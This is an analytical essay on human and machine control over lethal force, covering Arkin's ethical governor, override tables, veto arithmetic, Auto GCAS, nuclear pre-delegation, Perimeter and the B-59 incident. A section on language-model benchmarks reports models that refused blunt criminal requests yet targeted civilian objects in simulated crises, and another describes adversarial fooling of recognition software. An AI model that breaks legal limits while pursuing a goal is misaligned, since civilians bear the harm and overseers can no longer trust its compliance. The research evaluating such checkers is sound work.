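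The memorandum doesn't prevent the military from locking its own munitions, as long as the government controls the keys. A contractor that ran the signing servers could keep every munition locked by shutting the servers down, so the government would have to run them itself or be able to take them over immediately. If allies bought these munitions and Washington kept the root key, they would depend on the United States in the way the memorandum forbids American forces to depend on a company.

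## Could a machine hold the second key?

A machine could hold a second key if its software checked each proposed attack and blocked those that broke programmed rules. Unlike a cryptographic lock, this software could assess the target, for example by recognizing an ambulance on camera. The best-known design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues at Georgia Tech developed in the late 2000s with US Army funding.

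### How Arkin's ethical governor works

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin's team named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. Every lethal action has to pass through it, and the robot doesn't fire if the attack would break a rule.

The rules are either prohibitions or obligations. Prohibitions come mainly from the law of war and stay in the robot's long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for the current mission. The robot may fire only if it has identified the target with enough certainty, no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Once these conditions are met, it must still pass a proportionality step before firing, which weighs expected harm to civilians against the target's importance.

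In one of the team's simulations, a drone finds an enemy convoy inside an approved attack zone. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south.

1. The control software proposes an attack, as the team had set it to do for every enemy target it identified.
2. The governor turns sensor and mission data into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the zone".
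3. It checks the prohibitions and finds that none applies.
4. It checks the obligations and finds one that does: "Enemy convoys must be engaged."
5. It takes the most effective weapon, a 500-pound bomb, and searches for a place to drop it. It rejects any release point that would damage the hospital or the apartment building.
6. It finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although people in the taxi may die.

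The governor allowed the risk to the taxi because a table in its software permitted a low level of civilian harm for a target rated 2 out of 5 in importance. The team called the values in the table purely hypothetical. A military using such a system would have to decide in advance how many civilian deaths each grade of target could justify.

The search also stops at the first acceptable weapon. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles, which in the simulation endangered civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The missiles had a 20 percent chance of disabling the convoy, compared with 90 percent for the bomb. The governor never compared the two weapons, so nobody learned whether a few missiles would have disabled the convoy without harming the taxi.

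In a second simulation, the drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack outright because the rule protecting cultural property applies. The scenario recreates a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral.

In both cases the simulator supplied the facts. Arkin's team stated as a major assumption that robots would one day identify targets accurately in the confusion of war. The simulations show that the logic follows its rules, but they involved no real weapon, live sensors or enemy trying to deceive the drone. They therefore can't show how often the drone would recognize a cemetery through a real camera. Arkin's first long report on the design calls its steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" (quoted in Schneier, 2008, *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*).

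### Who can overrule the governor?

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) applies a two-person rule to firing against the governor's veto. Two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each enter a code. One operator alone can stop an attack that the governor has permitted.

| Governor | Human override | Result |
|---|---|---|
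| Do not fire | None | Weapon can't fire |
| Do not fire | Two people | Weapon can fire |
| Fire | None | Weapon fires |
| Fire | One operator | Weapon can't fire |

Before releasing the weapon, the operator must read and tick off each rule the attack would break. The system then reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against such overrides and add that it may be wise to leave the option out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

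Arkin and colleagues implement the table with an "exclusive or", so an override reverses whatever the governor has set. This is dangerous if the governor's setting changes during an override. Suppose an operator stops a permitted attack, and a moment later the governor detects a civilian and changes its setting to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that setting too, and the weapon can fire. Separate commands for stopping and releasing would avoid this.

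### Vetoing and authorizing

Arkin's governor can veto an attack, but it also chooses the weapon and the release point, and the robot can fire on the governor's permission without a person approving the shot. Software therefore holds both keys at the moment of attack. The operator consents before the mission by reading and accepting each obligation, then typing his or her name to take responsibility.

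Giving a machine only a veto is a more modest step than letting it authorize attacks. If a person must approve every attack and the machine can only block, the weapon cannot fire at anything the person hasn't approved. The machine can still make mistakes, either by allowing an attack it should have stopped or by stopping one it should have allowed. A machine that can authorize attacks could also start a wrongful one that no person would have approved.

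This advantage holds only if people keep checking as carefully as before. Given what experiments show about automation bias, some would probably come to treat the absence of a veto as approval.

### Weapons that abort near a red cross

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose "MinAI", a veto with far fewer rules. People choose the target in the usual way. The weapon aborts only if it unexpectedly detects something the law protects, such as a red cross, a listed hospital or a sign of surrender. It doesn't weigh civilian deaths against military gain. Galliott and Scholz think Arkin's governor is more likely to introduce fatal errors because it has to interpret much more.

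For the tank-hunting munition in earlier examples, this would mean breaking off its dive if an ambulance marked with a red cross came into view. Some of the necessary technology exists. Riotact (2023) quotes Christine Boshuijzen-Van Burken, an ethics researcher at UNSW Canberra, on vision software that can detect red cross and red crescent symbols. The Australian company Athena AI sells software that identifies targets and protected objects. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, the company says Australia's defense science agency assessed the software in an exercise where civilians and protected people changed roles.

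Checking coordinates is easier than recognizing symbols. Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* compares Arkin's cemetery simulation with the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in October 2015. According to the US military's investigation, the aircrew radioed their target's coordinates to headquarters just before firing. Headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital but didn't notice the match. A computer could have made that comparison almost instantly.

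The school in Minab is a harder case because it had no protective emblem for a missile to recognize, and a coordinate check would have helped only if it used a map more recent than the target list.

The two designs also behave differently when a sensor fails. If dust covers the camera, Arkin's robot can't identify the target and holds fire. A MinAI weapon detects no red cross and continues its attack. Arkin's default protects civilians better, but MinAI's is easier for a military to accept because a dirty lens doesn't stop an attack.

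### The arithmetic of false vetoes

Suppose commanders propose 1,000 attacks, of which 20 are unlawful, and the software blocks 90 percent of the unlawful attacks and 5 percent of the lawful ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Lawful attacks | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The veto stops 18 unlawful attacks and reduces the unlawful share of the attacks that go ahead from 2 percent to about 0.2 percent. But 49 of its 67 vetoes are wrong, because lawful attacks far outnumber unlawful ones, just as friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles around the Patriots. For at least half the vetoes to be right, the software could wrongly block no more than about 1.8 percent of lawful attacks.

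When commanders order fewer unlawful attacks, the same software blocks more lawful attacks for each unlawful one it stops. If only 2 of the 1,000 attacks were unlawful, the ratio would be about 28 to 1.

A commander who finds that nearly three in four vetoes are wrong will want to use the override, so the benefit depends on how carefully people use the override.

| What commanders do with the 67 vetoes | Unlawful attacks stopped | Lawful attacks blocked |
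|---|---|---|
| Accept them all | 18 | 49 |
| Override four in five without looking | About 4 | About 10 |
| Examine each, then release 90% of the lawful attacks and 20% of the unlawful ones | About 14 | About 5 |
| Override them all | 0 | 0 |

Examining each veto gives by far the best result. The software has in effect sorted the attacks, so people can examine 67 cases, more than a quarter of them unlawful, instead of all 1,000. Overriding vetoes without examining them loses most of the benefit and leaves the proportion of wrong vetoes unchanged.

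Arkin's two codes and automatic report to lawyers would discourage careless overrides. They would also slow down the 49 justified ones, and a unit under fire would soon ask for an easier procedure. A military could instead make the software less strict. If it blocked 60 percent of unlawful attacks and 1 percent of lawful ones, it would stop 12 unlawful attacks and about 10 lawful ones. More unlawful attacks would get through, but just over half of the vetoes would be right, so commanders would have a reason to take them seriously.

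### A machine override that pilots accept

Software on American fighter jets can already override the pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control when a jet is about to fly into the ground, for example because the pilot is disoriented or has blacked out. It continually predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the predicted path touches the terrain, the autopilot rolls the jet upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, according to Air Force Reserve Command.

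Ground collisions accounted for about half of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. Air Combat Command reports that tests completed in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By May 2020 the system had saved ten pilots and nine F-16s, according to a Lockheed Martin count reproduced by Defence Blog. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes continuing work to expand and upgrade it.

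Its designers took false alarms seriously. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to an open-source version, lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and avoid ground collisions. Preventing crashes comes last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. Engineers are still working on the problem. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) aims to distinguish needless recoveries from necessary ones and eliminate the needless ones.

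Pilots insisted on final authority, so the test team at first let them override the autopilot at any time. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, says in an account hosted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace center, that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team then locked pilots out of roll and yaw during a recovery and let them only pull up harder. A pilot can still switch the whole system off with a paddle on the control stick.

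This is good evidence that professionals will accept a machine's override if it is almost always right, but weaker evidence that a targeting veto could be right as often. Unlike many targets, a mountain doesn't move and isn't hidden or disguised, and pilots almost never want to hit one. Whether an attack is lawful may depend on who is inside a building and what the attacker hopes to gain. A needless pull-up usually wastes a few seconds, but a needless veto may let an enemy tank fire on friendly troops.

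Auto GCAS's priorities are also a poor fit for a targeting veto. When its data may be unreliable, Auto GCAS does nothing and leaves the pilot in control. A targeting veto that did nothing in that situation would let the attack proceed.

### Language models as checkers

Large language models can process orders and legal texts that would be hard to turn into Arkin's logical rules, so researchers have begun to test how well they answer questions about the law of war. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81 to 95 percent. The models refused at most 1.7 percent of questions, apparently sometimes because words such as "engage" triggered their safety filters.

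The questions test knowledge of rules more than judgment. One describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians, and the correct answer is that it may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A checker in use would have to judge whether 15 deaths are excessive. Johns and colleagues found that models did worse on questions that required weighing competing values. They suggest a separate compliance checker that flags possible violations and passes doubtful cases to a person. They also note that their benchmark leaves out sensor uncertainty and enemy deception.

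*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real decisions by testing the plans nine models produced for 136 anonymized scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92 percent of the points where a legal limit applied, and the worst, the small model Llama-3.2-3B, at 31 percent. Most violations happened because a model failed to identify that a limit applied. Identifying limits is the main skill a checker needs, and Claude identified about 90 percent of them and Llama about 25 percent.

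A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to how lawful its plans were. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios, more than twice as many as Claude, but its plans for the rest complied with the law less often than Claude's. A military therefore can't just pick the model that refuses most as its checker.

Small models matter because a munition that loses its radio link can use only its onboard computer. On a gaming laptop, the three small models averaged 17 to 31 seconds per decision, against a five-second limit. Compressing Llama to save memory cut its compliance to 7.5 percent. Newer models would probably do better on both speed and compliance, but on these results, a language-model checker belonged at headquarters rather than inside the weapon.

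Models are better at refusing openly criminal requests. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which eight models received 322 prompts asking for help with legal violations, such as targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and some, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98 percent. The paper warns that such refusals may not last in longer or more autonomous tasks.

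*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) also supports the warning. It put GPT-4o and two other models in charge of decisions in 90 simulated crises. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent. GPT-4o also tied for the top score in the multiple-choice test. A model can thus answer questions about the rules correctly and refuse a blunt request to break them, yet break them while pursuing a goal. Unlawful attacks are rarely labeled as unlawful, so the simulated crises are a better guide to how a model would perform as a weapon's planner. Neither kind of test measures how many unlawful attacks a model would catch, or how many lawful ones it would block, if its only job were to check someone else's plan.

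### Objections and replies

Many lawyers and ethicists doubt that anyone can reduce the law to rules. An attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula converts one into the other. ICRC's *AI, war and (in)humanity* (2025), an article on the Red Cross committee's law and policy blog, adds that emotions are indispensable to flexible moral reasoning. Arkin emphasizes the harm fear does. A robot need not defend itself, so it can hold fire at a risk few soldiers would accept. His point about self-defense is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection about proportionality, which his prototype judges using an invented table. Galliott and Scholz have the better reply, which is that a veto can enforce a few clear prohibitions and leave the weighing to people.

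Someone still has to write the machine's rules. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) see the question of who sets the limits for military AI as central to the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Arkin would make the people who write each rule and those who translate it into code formally responsible for it.

Sensors also can't see a person's legal status or intentions. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a farmer guarding his animals. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, argues that the autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. Like Ramos, *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* argues that some settings, such as air combat, hardly raise the problem, but that doesn't help in a city. A narrow veto is easier there because it only has to recognize marked or listed things, so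 it would protect an ambulance but not a family in an unmarked car.

Enemies can also imitate protected signs. If an army painted red crosses on its ammunition trucks, a simple veto would protect them. Galliott and Scholz reply that the Red Cross could help identify false sites and that their weapon aborts only for *unexpected* signs. If the people planning the attack know that an emblem is fake, they can mark it as expected so that the weapon doesn't abort. This deals with the deception but weakens the veto, because the planners can also switch it off for a target whose emblem they wrongly believe is fake.

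Small visual changes can fool recognition software too. In one experiment, researchers marked stop signs to look worn, and software classified them as speed-limit signs every time. Galliott and Scholz cite a second team, which found no errors with software that first locates the sign in the whole scene. But in 2018, Shang-Tse Chen and colleagues printed stop signs that fooled a detector of this type. An enemy could use such a trick to hide a real red cross from a weapon, or to make the software detect one where a person would see none.

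**Responsibility.** The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that using fully autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could fairly answer for war crimes the weapons commit. Arkin and colleagues reply that their system makes responsibility explicit by requiring the operator to accept each obligation by name. Another philosopher, Andreas Matthias, had argued that it is unjust to blame people for a learning machine whose behavior they can't predict. Arkin responded by keeping opaque machine learning out of the governor and allowing no changes to its rules during a mission. This keeps the rules predictable, but they depend on the output of recognition software, which in modern systems learns from data.

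The typed name is better at establishing whom to blame than at making anyone careful. In 2009, Arkin and colleagues were still investigating whether their warnings made users follow the law more closely. In their completed test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and they checked only that the system displayed the right warnings.

### When the veto shares the weapon's sensors

In Arkin's design, the governor relies on the same perception system as the software that proposes the attack, although it can add outside intelligence. It therefore applies the rules independently but has little independent information about the facts. If the perception system labels a school bus as an armored vehicle, the governor will apply its rules as if the bus were an armored vehicle.

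This could remove most of the benefit in the earlier arithmetic. Suppose 12 of the 20 unlawful attacks result from a wrong label that the veto also accepts. The veto catches none of those 12 and 90 percent of the other 8, or about 7, while still blocking 49 lawful attacks. Suppose also that human reviewers used to catch 10 of the 20 but stop checking once the software is in use. Adding the second key then raises the number of unlawful attacks that go ahead from 10 to 13.

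Using a language model to check another copy of itself raises the same problem, because the second copy may miss a limit that the first one missed. Research can have this weakness too. In Li and colleagues' study, three of the nine models tested also graded the answers, including their own, though they used checklists written by military lawyers.

Auto GCAS avoids much of the problem because it relies on satellite navigation and a terrain map, which still work when the pilot is dizzy or unconscious. A targeting veto would need a similar separation. It could compare the target's coordinates with a frequently updated list of hospitals and schools that humanitarian organizations help to maintain, or use a second type of sensor and recognition software that another company trained on different data. An enemy who faked the satellite signals could still cause errors in the coordinate check, so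 the munition would also need another way to determine its position.

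## Why does authority to fire move downward when time is short?

Authority to fire moves downward when time is short because permission from above may arrive too late for the weapon to do any good. A commander then loses the option to fire unless somebody has given permission in advance. A second key makes a late approval more likely because each extra approver lengthens the wait.

Feaver and Geers point out that pre-delegation, or permission given in advance, is as old as war. Before long-distance communications, naval captains sailed with written orders for situations in which nobody could reach them. Feaver and Geers also give an argument for it besides speed, quoting Dave Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, who said in 2014 that engagement authority belongs with the people closest to the problem, who can see what is happening.

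The political scientist Vipin Narang separates the authority to use a weapon from the ability to use it. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (2019), he argues that every nuclear state hands over the ability at some point, but that states differ in when. For a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link (PAL), this means providing a code. A crew with a conventional weapon usually has the ability already, so it needs only a change in orders to fire.

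### Eisenhower's advance permission

Nuclear air-defense weapons were the first pressing case. By the mid-1950s the United States planned to use nuclear warheads against Soviet bombers, and an officer might not have time to telephone the president before they arrived. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, by James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, dates the first authorization to April 18, 1956. That authorization covered air attacks on the United States, its territories and its coastal air-defense zones. The memo analyzes a draft of the wider instructions that followed.

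Feaver and Geers consider defensive weapons the strongest case for nuclear pre-delegation. Such weapons are useful only briefly, and they would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, whereas an offensive weapon would have exploded on enemy territory and greatly increased the pressure to escalate.

The permission soon spread beyond air defense.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| April 1956 | Eisenhower permits nuclear weapons against air attack |
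| May 1957 | He extends this to sea attack, attacks on US forces abroad and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States, once detailed instructions are ready |
| Late 1959 | He approves instructions for the Atlantic, European and strategic bomber commanders |
| 1961 | Kennedy leaves the instructions in place |
| March 1964 | Johnson approves instructions "basically the same" as Eisenhower's |
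| October 1968 | Johnson replaces the automatic full nuclear response with more limited options |

Most of this chronology comes from documents that the National Security Archive, a private research group, obtained and published, beginning with *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998).

Eisenhower attached conditions to the authority he gave commanders in advance. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the instructions covered only major attacks, and the authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor. Before retaliating for an attack on the continental United States, a commander had to know that a nuclear attack had occurred there. Commanders also had to respect agreements with the countries that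 hosted their forces. A February 1957 draft limited them to the size and number of weapons they needed and required an immediate report to the president, according to *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020).

Eisenhower also worried about how far down the permission would go. The 1957 authorization let it pass to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. The National Security Archive reports that by December 1958 he did not want even the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe to receive permission without his specific approval. He expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions.

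Lay found loose wording in the 1958 draft. It defined an attack as a major assault, but gave as an example a single submarine trying to enter a US harbor underwater. It let a commander assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might come from a Middle Eastern country instead. He also noted that permission to strike all the attacking forces, including those inside Soviet bloc territory, could amount to permission to retaliate. Anyone who defines a target class for an autonomous weapon faces the same difficulties.

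### What Kennedy and Johnson did

In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, an aide, warned the new president, Kennedy, that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian attack and couldn't reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Blair (2014) writes in *Mad Fiction* that Kennedy neither revoked Eisenhower's instructions nor signed new ones, because he feared that overruling such a revered general would hurt his standing at the Pentagon. General Thomas Power, who commanded the strategic bombers and missiles during the Cuban missile crisis, had no doubt that he could order a strike if he lost contact with Kennedy.

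Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental nuclear explosion for an all-out attack. He thought only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. Fourteen months later, he nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve the updated instructions.

Bundy summarized the rules for Johnson in September 1964. Commanders could use nuclear weapons without consulting the president only against threatening military targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas. For other attacks, they had to "make every effort" to consult him, as far as they could while preserving their commands. If the Soviets attacked US forces overseas and a commander couldn't reach the president in time, the commander could strike the attackers but not Soviet territory, unless the United States was also under attack. Johnson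 had just denied during an election campaign that any such authority existed, and he did not correct the record.

Until 1968, standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. This applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental and only one of the two countries was responsible (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended a change, and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told him, "This was dangerous." The revised instructions allowed a limited response against the country responsible and required a conventional response to a conventional attack.

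### Why civilians accepted it

Feaver and Geers explain pre-delegation mostly as a reasonable response to a difficult problem. An enemy that killed the president or cut communications could have made the US arsenal useless without destroying it. Constitutional succession might have been too slow, and few of the people in line would have been ready to run a nuclear war. Passing command automatically down a military chain was legally doubtful and could have left several people acting as president as communications links failed and recovered. Communications that could survive any attack would have been prohibitively expensive, if engineers could build them at all. Pre-delegation cost almost nothing and left the president in control of its terms.

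The drawback was that a pre-delegated commander needed to have everything required to issue a valid order, so neither a permissive action link (PAL) nor a missing code could be allowed to block it. The officers who received the order would therefore have no way to tell whether the commander was using the authority properly.

Bruce Blair put more weight on military pressure and weak civilian oversight. In his account, secret studies found that a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and cut off its orders. Planners at Strategic Air Command then built a system that pushed presidents toward launching quickly, often without the presidents understanding it.

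The two accounts fit different presidents. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and repeatedly tightened their language, which suggests he acted deliberately. Kennedy's silence looks more like the loss of control that Blair describes.

Historians still can't say whether the practice ended, or exactly when. Feaver and Geers cite reports that the United States planned to revoke some or all of it in 1976. In a 2017 BloombergQuint interview, *Trump and the Nuclear Football*, Blair said that every president from Eisenhower through Reagan signed such instructions, though Kennedy straddled the issue. He said the government rolled them back at the end of the Cold War. The public does not know whether any exist now. Much of the old text is also missing. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, for example, censors removed the rest of the instruction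 for responding to a confirmed nuclear attack on the United States.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union faced the same danger but did not want to give its generals launch authority in advance. Blair attributes this to a political culture of centralized control. Soviet engineers instead built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, a system to order retaliation if the leadership was dead or cut off. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it:

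1. In a crisis, the general staff sends a radio station a message that contains part of the codes for unlocking the missiles. This activates the system.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear explosions have occurred nearby.
3. If both have happened, the equipment forms a launch order and sends it to special rockets as far as 600 miles away.
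4. Those rockets launch automatically and fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes, transmitting the order.
5. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their local crews.

Blair wrote that a small team had to be present at the station to carry out mechanical procedures. The important question is whether the team could have stopped a launch, and published accounts disagree on how automatic the system was. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes it as automatic or semi-automatic depending on the setting. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* reports wide disagreement about its autonomy and whether it still exists.

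Perimeter still required human consent, but the general staff gave it when it activated the system, as a ship's crew does when it turns on an automatic gun. In the American system, an officer judged whether the conditions for retaliation had arisen, while the Soviet system relied on sensors for much of that judgment.

WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a Wired article in which two people with knowledge of Perimeter said its purpose was to restrain hasty leaders. A leader who is sure of retaliation can wait when a warning is ambiguous. This is a good argument for the design, but the Soviets also adopted a policy of launching on warning, so they evidently did not rely on Perimeter alone to give them time.

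### The submarine B-59

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US warships used practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow. According to the National Security Archive (2012), Soviet captains had oral instructions to use nuclear torpedoes if an American attack punctured their submarines' hulls.

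In the popular version of the B-59 incident, Captain Valentin Savitsky wanted to fire but needed the consent of two other senior officers, and Vasily Arkhipov refused. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* describes this three-officer rule but calls the details controversial. The Past's *Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the other submarines needed only two officers to agree. If that is right, B-59 required a third officer's consent only because Arkhipov, a senior officer of the submarine brigade, happened to be aboard.

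The witnesses tell different stories.

| Witness | Where B-59 was | What stopped the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov, radio intercept officer | Underwater | Savitsky controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and surfaced |
| Anatoly Leonenko, torpedo officer | On the surface, after a US aircraft had fired near it | A signals officer got stuck in the hatch, and Arkhipov saw the Americans signaling an apology |
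| Ryurik Ketov, captain of another submarine | On the surface | Arkhipov called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer |
| Arkhipov, speaking in 1997 | On the surface | It became clear that the aircraft had not fired at the submarine |

Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, argues that the first two accounts may describe separate moments on the same day. But Leonenko recalled preparations to fire after B-59 surfaced, while Ketov, who was not aboard, said the order never got that far. Arkhipov did not mention a nuclear weapon or his own role in his only known public account, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in English. Russian documents on the mission are still classified.

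The evidence for a formal three-key rule is therefore weak. In the passage from Orlov published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky consults the other two officers, but nobody casts a veto. There is stronger evidence that Savitsky came close to using the torpedo and that a colleague helped calm him.

If the account that places the submarine on the surface is true, Arkhipov was useful because he could see something Savitsky could not. Savitsky had started down the ladder believing the Americans were attacking, while Arkhipov was still on the tower and could see their signal lamp. A second officer in the control room below would have known only what Savitsky told him.

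### Hold, tight and free

Air defenders use pre-delegation every day. US and allied commanders issue weapons control orders that set in advance when units may fire at aircraft.

| Order | What a unit may fire at |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defense or on a formal order |
| Weapons tight | Aircraft it has positively identified as hostile |
| Weapons free | Any aircraft it has not positively identified as friendly |

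The orders differ most in how they treat unidentified aircraft. Suppose a battery is tracking 5 aircraft it knows are hostile, 25 it knows are friendly and 10 it can't identify. Under weapons tight it may fire only at the 5 hostile aircraft, while under weapons free it may also fire at the 10 unidentified ones. If 8 of those 10 are friendly jets with broken transponders, weapons free exposes all 8 to attack.

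A commander can loosen the order when a raid is coming and tighten it afterwards. The order is therefore a better-designed form of pre-delegation than Eisenhower's standing instructions, provided someone remembers to tighten it and the units are told of the change.

Units may fire in self-defense even under weapons hold, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 relied on that exception. Weapons tight would have forbidden the crew from firing on an unidentified aircraft, but the computer showed the Tornado as a missile, so they could fire without asking anyone. A machine's wrong label can thus lead a unit to fire when its commander has deliberately withheld permission.

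### Standing rules for self-defense

American commanders don't need permission to defend their units. The standing rules of engagement give them a right and a duty to respond to a hostile act or to demonstrated hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. A hostile act is often easy to recognize because someone has fired, but intent is much harder to judge from a radar track.

The US Navy made both kinds of error within 14 months. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark, which did not shoot back, and 37 sailors died. The military then revised its rules for the Persian Gulf to stress that captains need not wait for the first shot. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. The rule change was at most one cause of the shootdown, since the crew also misread what the aircraft was doing. But seeing a colleague blamed for waiting gives other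 commanders a strong reason to fire sooner.

### Strikes planned in advance

Authority can also move back up, most clearly for planned strikes. In 2013 President Obama required high-level review in Washington for counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones. President Trump gave commanders more freedom in 2017, President Biden tightened the rules again in 2022, and the second Trump administration loosened them in 2025.

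Authority to approve strikes moved up and down the chain of command between presidencies because presidents disagreed about how much risk to civilians they would accept and how far they trusted commanders, not because missile speeds changed. When a military has days to plan a strike, leaving the decision to a local commander is a political choice that urgency does little to justify.

### Drones over American bases

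The United States has recently moved authority downward at home in response to small drones. In December 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth signed guidance that lets base commanders act against drones before the aircraft cross the perimeter. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond 'fence line'* (2026) reports that the service secretaries may now decide which facilities get special protection. They can delegate that power to their service chiefs, according to ExecutiveGov, and base commanders had 60 days to write local procedures.

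The guidance also widened the definition of a threat to include unauthorized surveillance of a facility, and it lets a commander judge a drone by the "totality of circumstances", The Debrief reports. A drone moving at 20 meters per second covers a kilometer in 50 seconds, so it makes sense to let the commander on the spot decide. That argument is much weaker for a drone that hovers outside the fence taking pictures, which the wider definition also covers.

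Hegseth's memo of September 2026 mainly concerns the approvals a base needs before it can use its equipment, which are slower than permission to fire. It tells officials to use temporary or conditional approvals when tests show that the risk is low or manageable. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the base must notify the secretary's office, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), so a missed deadline escalates the request rather than approving it.

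A mistake over American soil could harm airline passengers or people on the ground. In November, federal agencies agreed to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety (Vincent, 2026).

### Pre-delegation to a machine

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 allows much the same arrangement with a machine in the officer's place. It exempts defenses against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior review on the same reasoning as Eisenhower's instructions, that some attacks leave no time to ask permission.

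The exemption doesn't itself authorize any shot. A commander or crew gives that permission by turning on the automatic mode.

| | Eisenhower's instructions | A ship's automatic anti-missile gun |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | The president | The commander or crew |
| Condition | A major attack, with no time to reach the president | An incoming missile that meets the software's criteria |
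| Who judges whether the condition is met | A senior commander | Software, with an operator watching |
| When permission ends | When the commander can reach the president | When the crew turns the mode off |

Feaver and Geers suggested that militaries might need "automated authority to respond" to cyberattacks, because an attack on a network can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence. They thought this authority would be easy to grant as long as the response was defensive.

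But the definition of defense can widen. Eisenhower's permission to fire expanded from air defense to retaliation in 13 months. The directive's newer exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles likewise lacks the time pressure that justified firing without first asking for approval.

### How to limit the drift

Eisenhower's instructions told commanders when their authority ended in a crisis, but the instructions themselves had no expiry date, so Kennedy could keep them by doing nothing. If they had expired with each presidency, he would have had to sign them or let them lapse, and someone might have reviewed the part about China before 1968. An expiry date would also suit a directive's exemptions or a standing order to use an automatic mode. For a munition, a signed order with an expiry time can enforce the limit electronically.

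**Narrow triggers.** The best rule in Bundy's summary gave commanders the most freedom high in the atmosphere and on the open sea, where Eisenhower thought a nuclear explosion would do much less harm to civilians. A conventional version could allow automatic fire at small, low-flying drones over water but require a person's approval for anything the size of an airliner. A trigger based on measurable speed, height or direction is easier to check than one based on intent. Such a trigger still depends on the sensors, as the Tornado's descent toward the Patriot battery showed.

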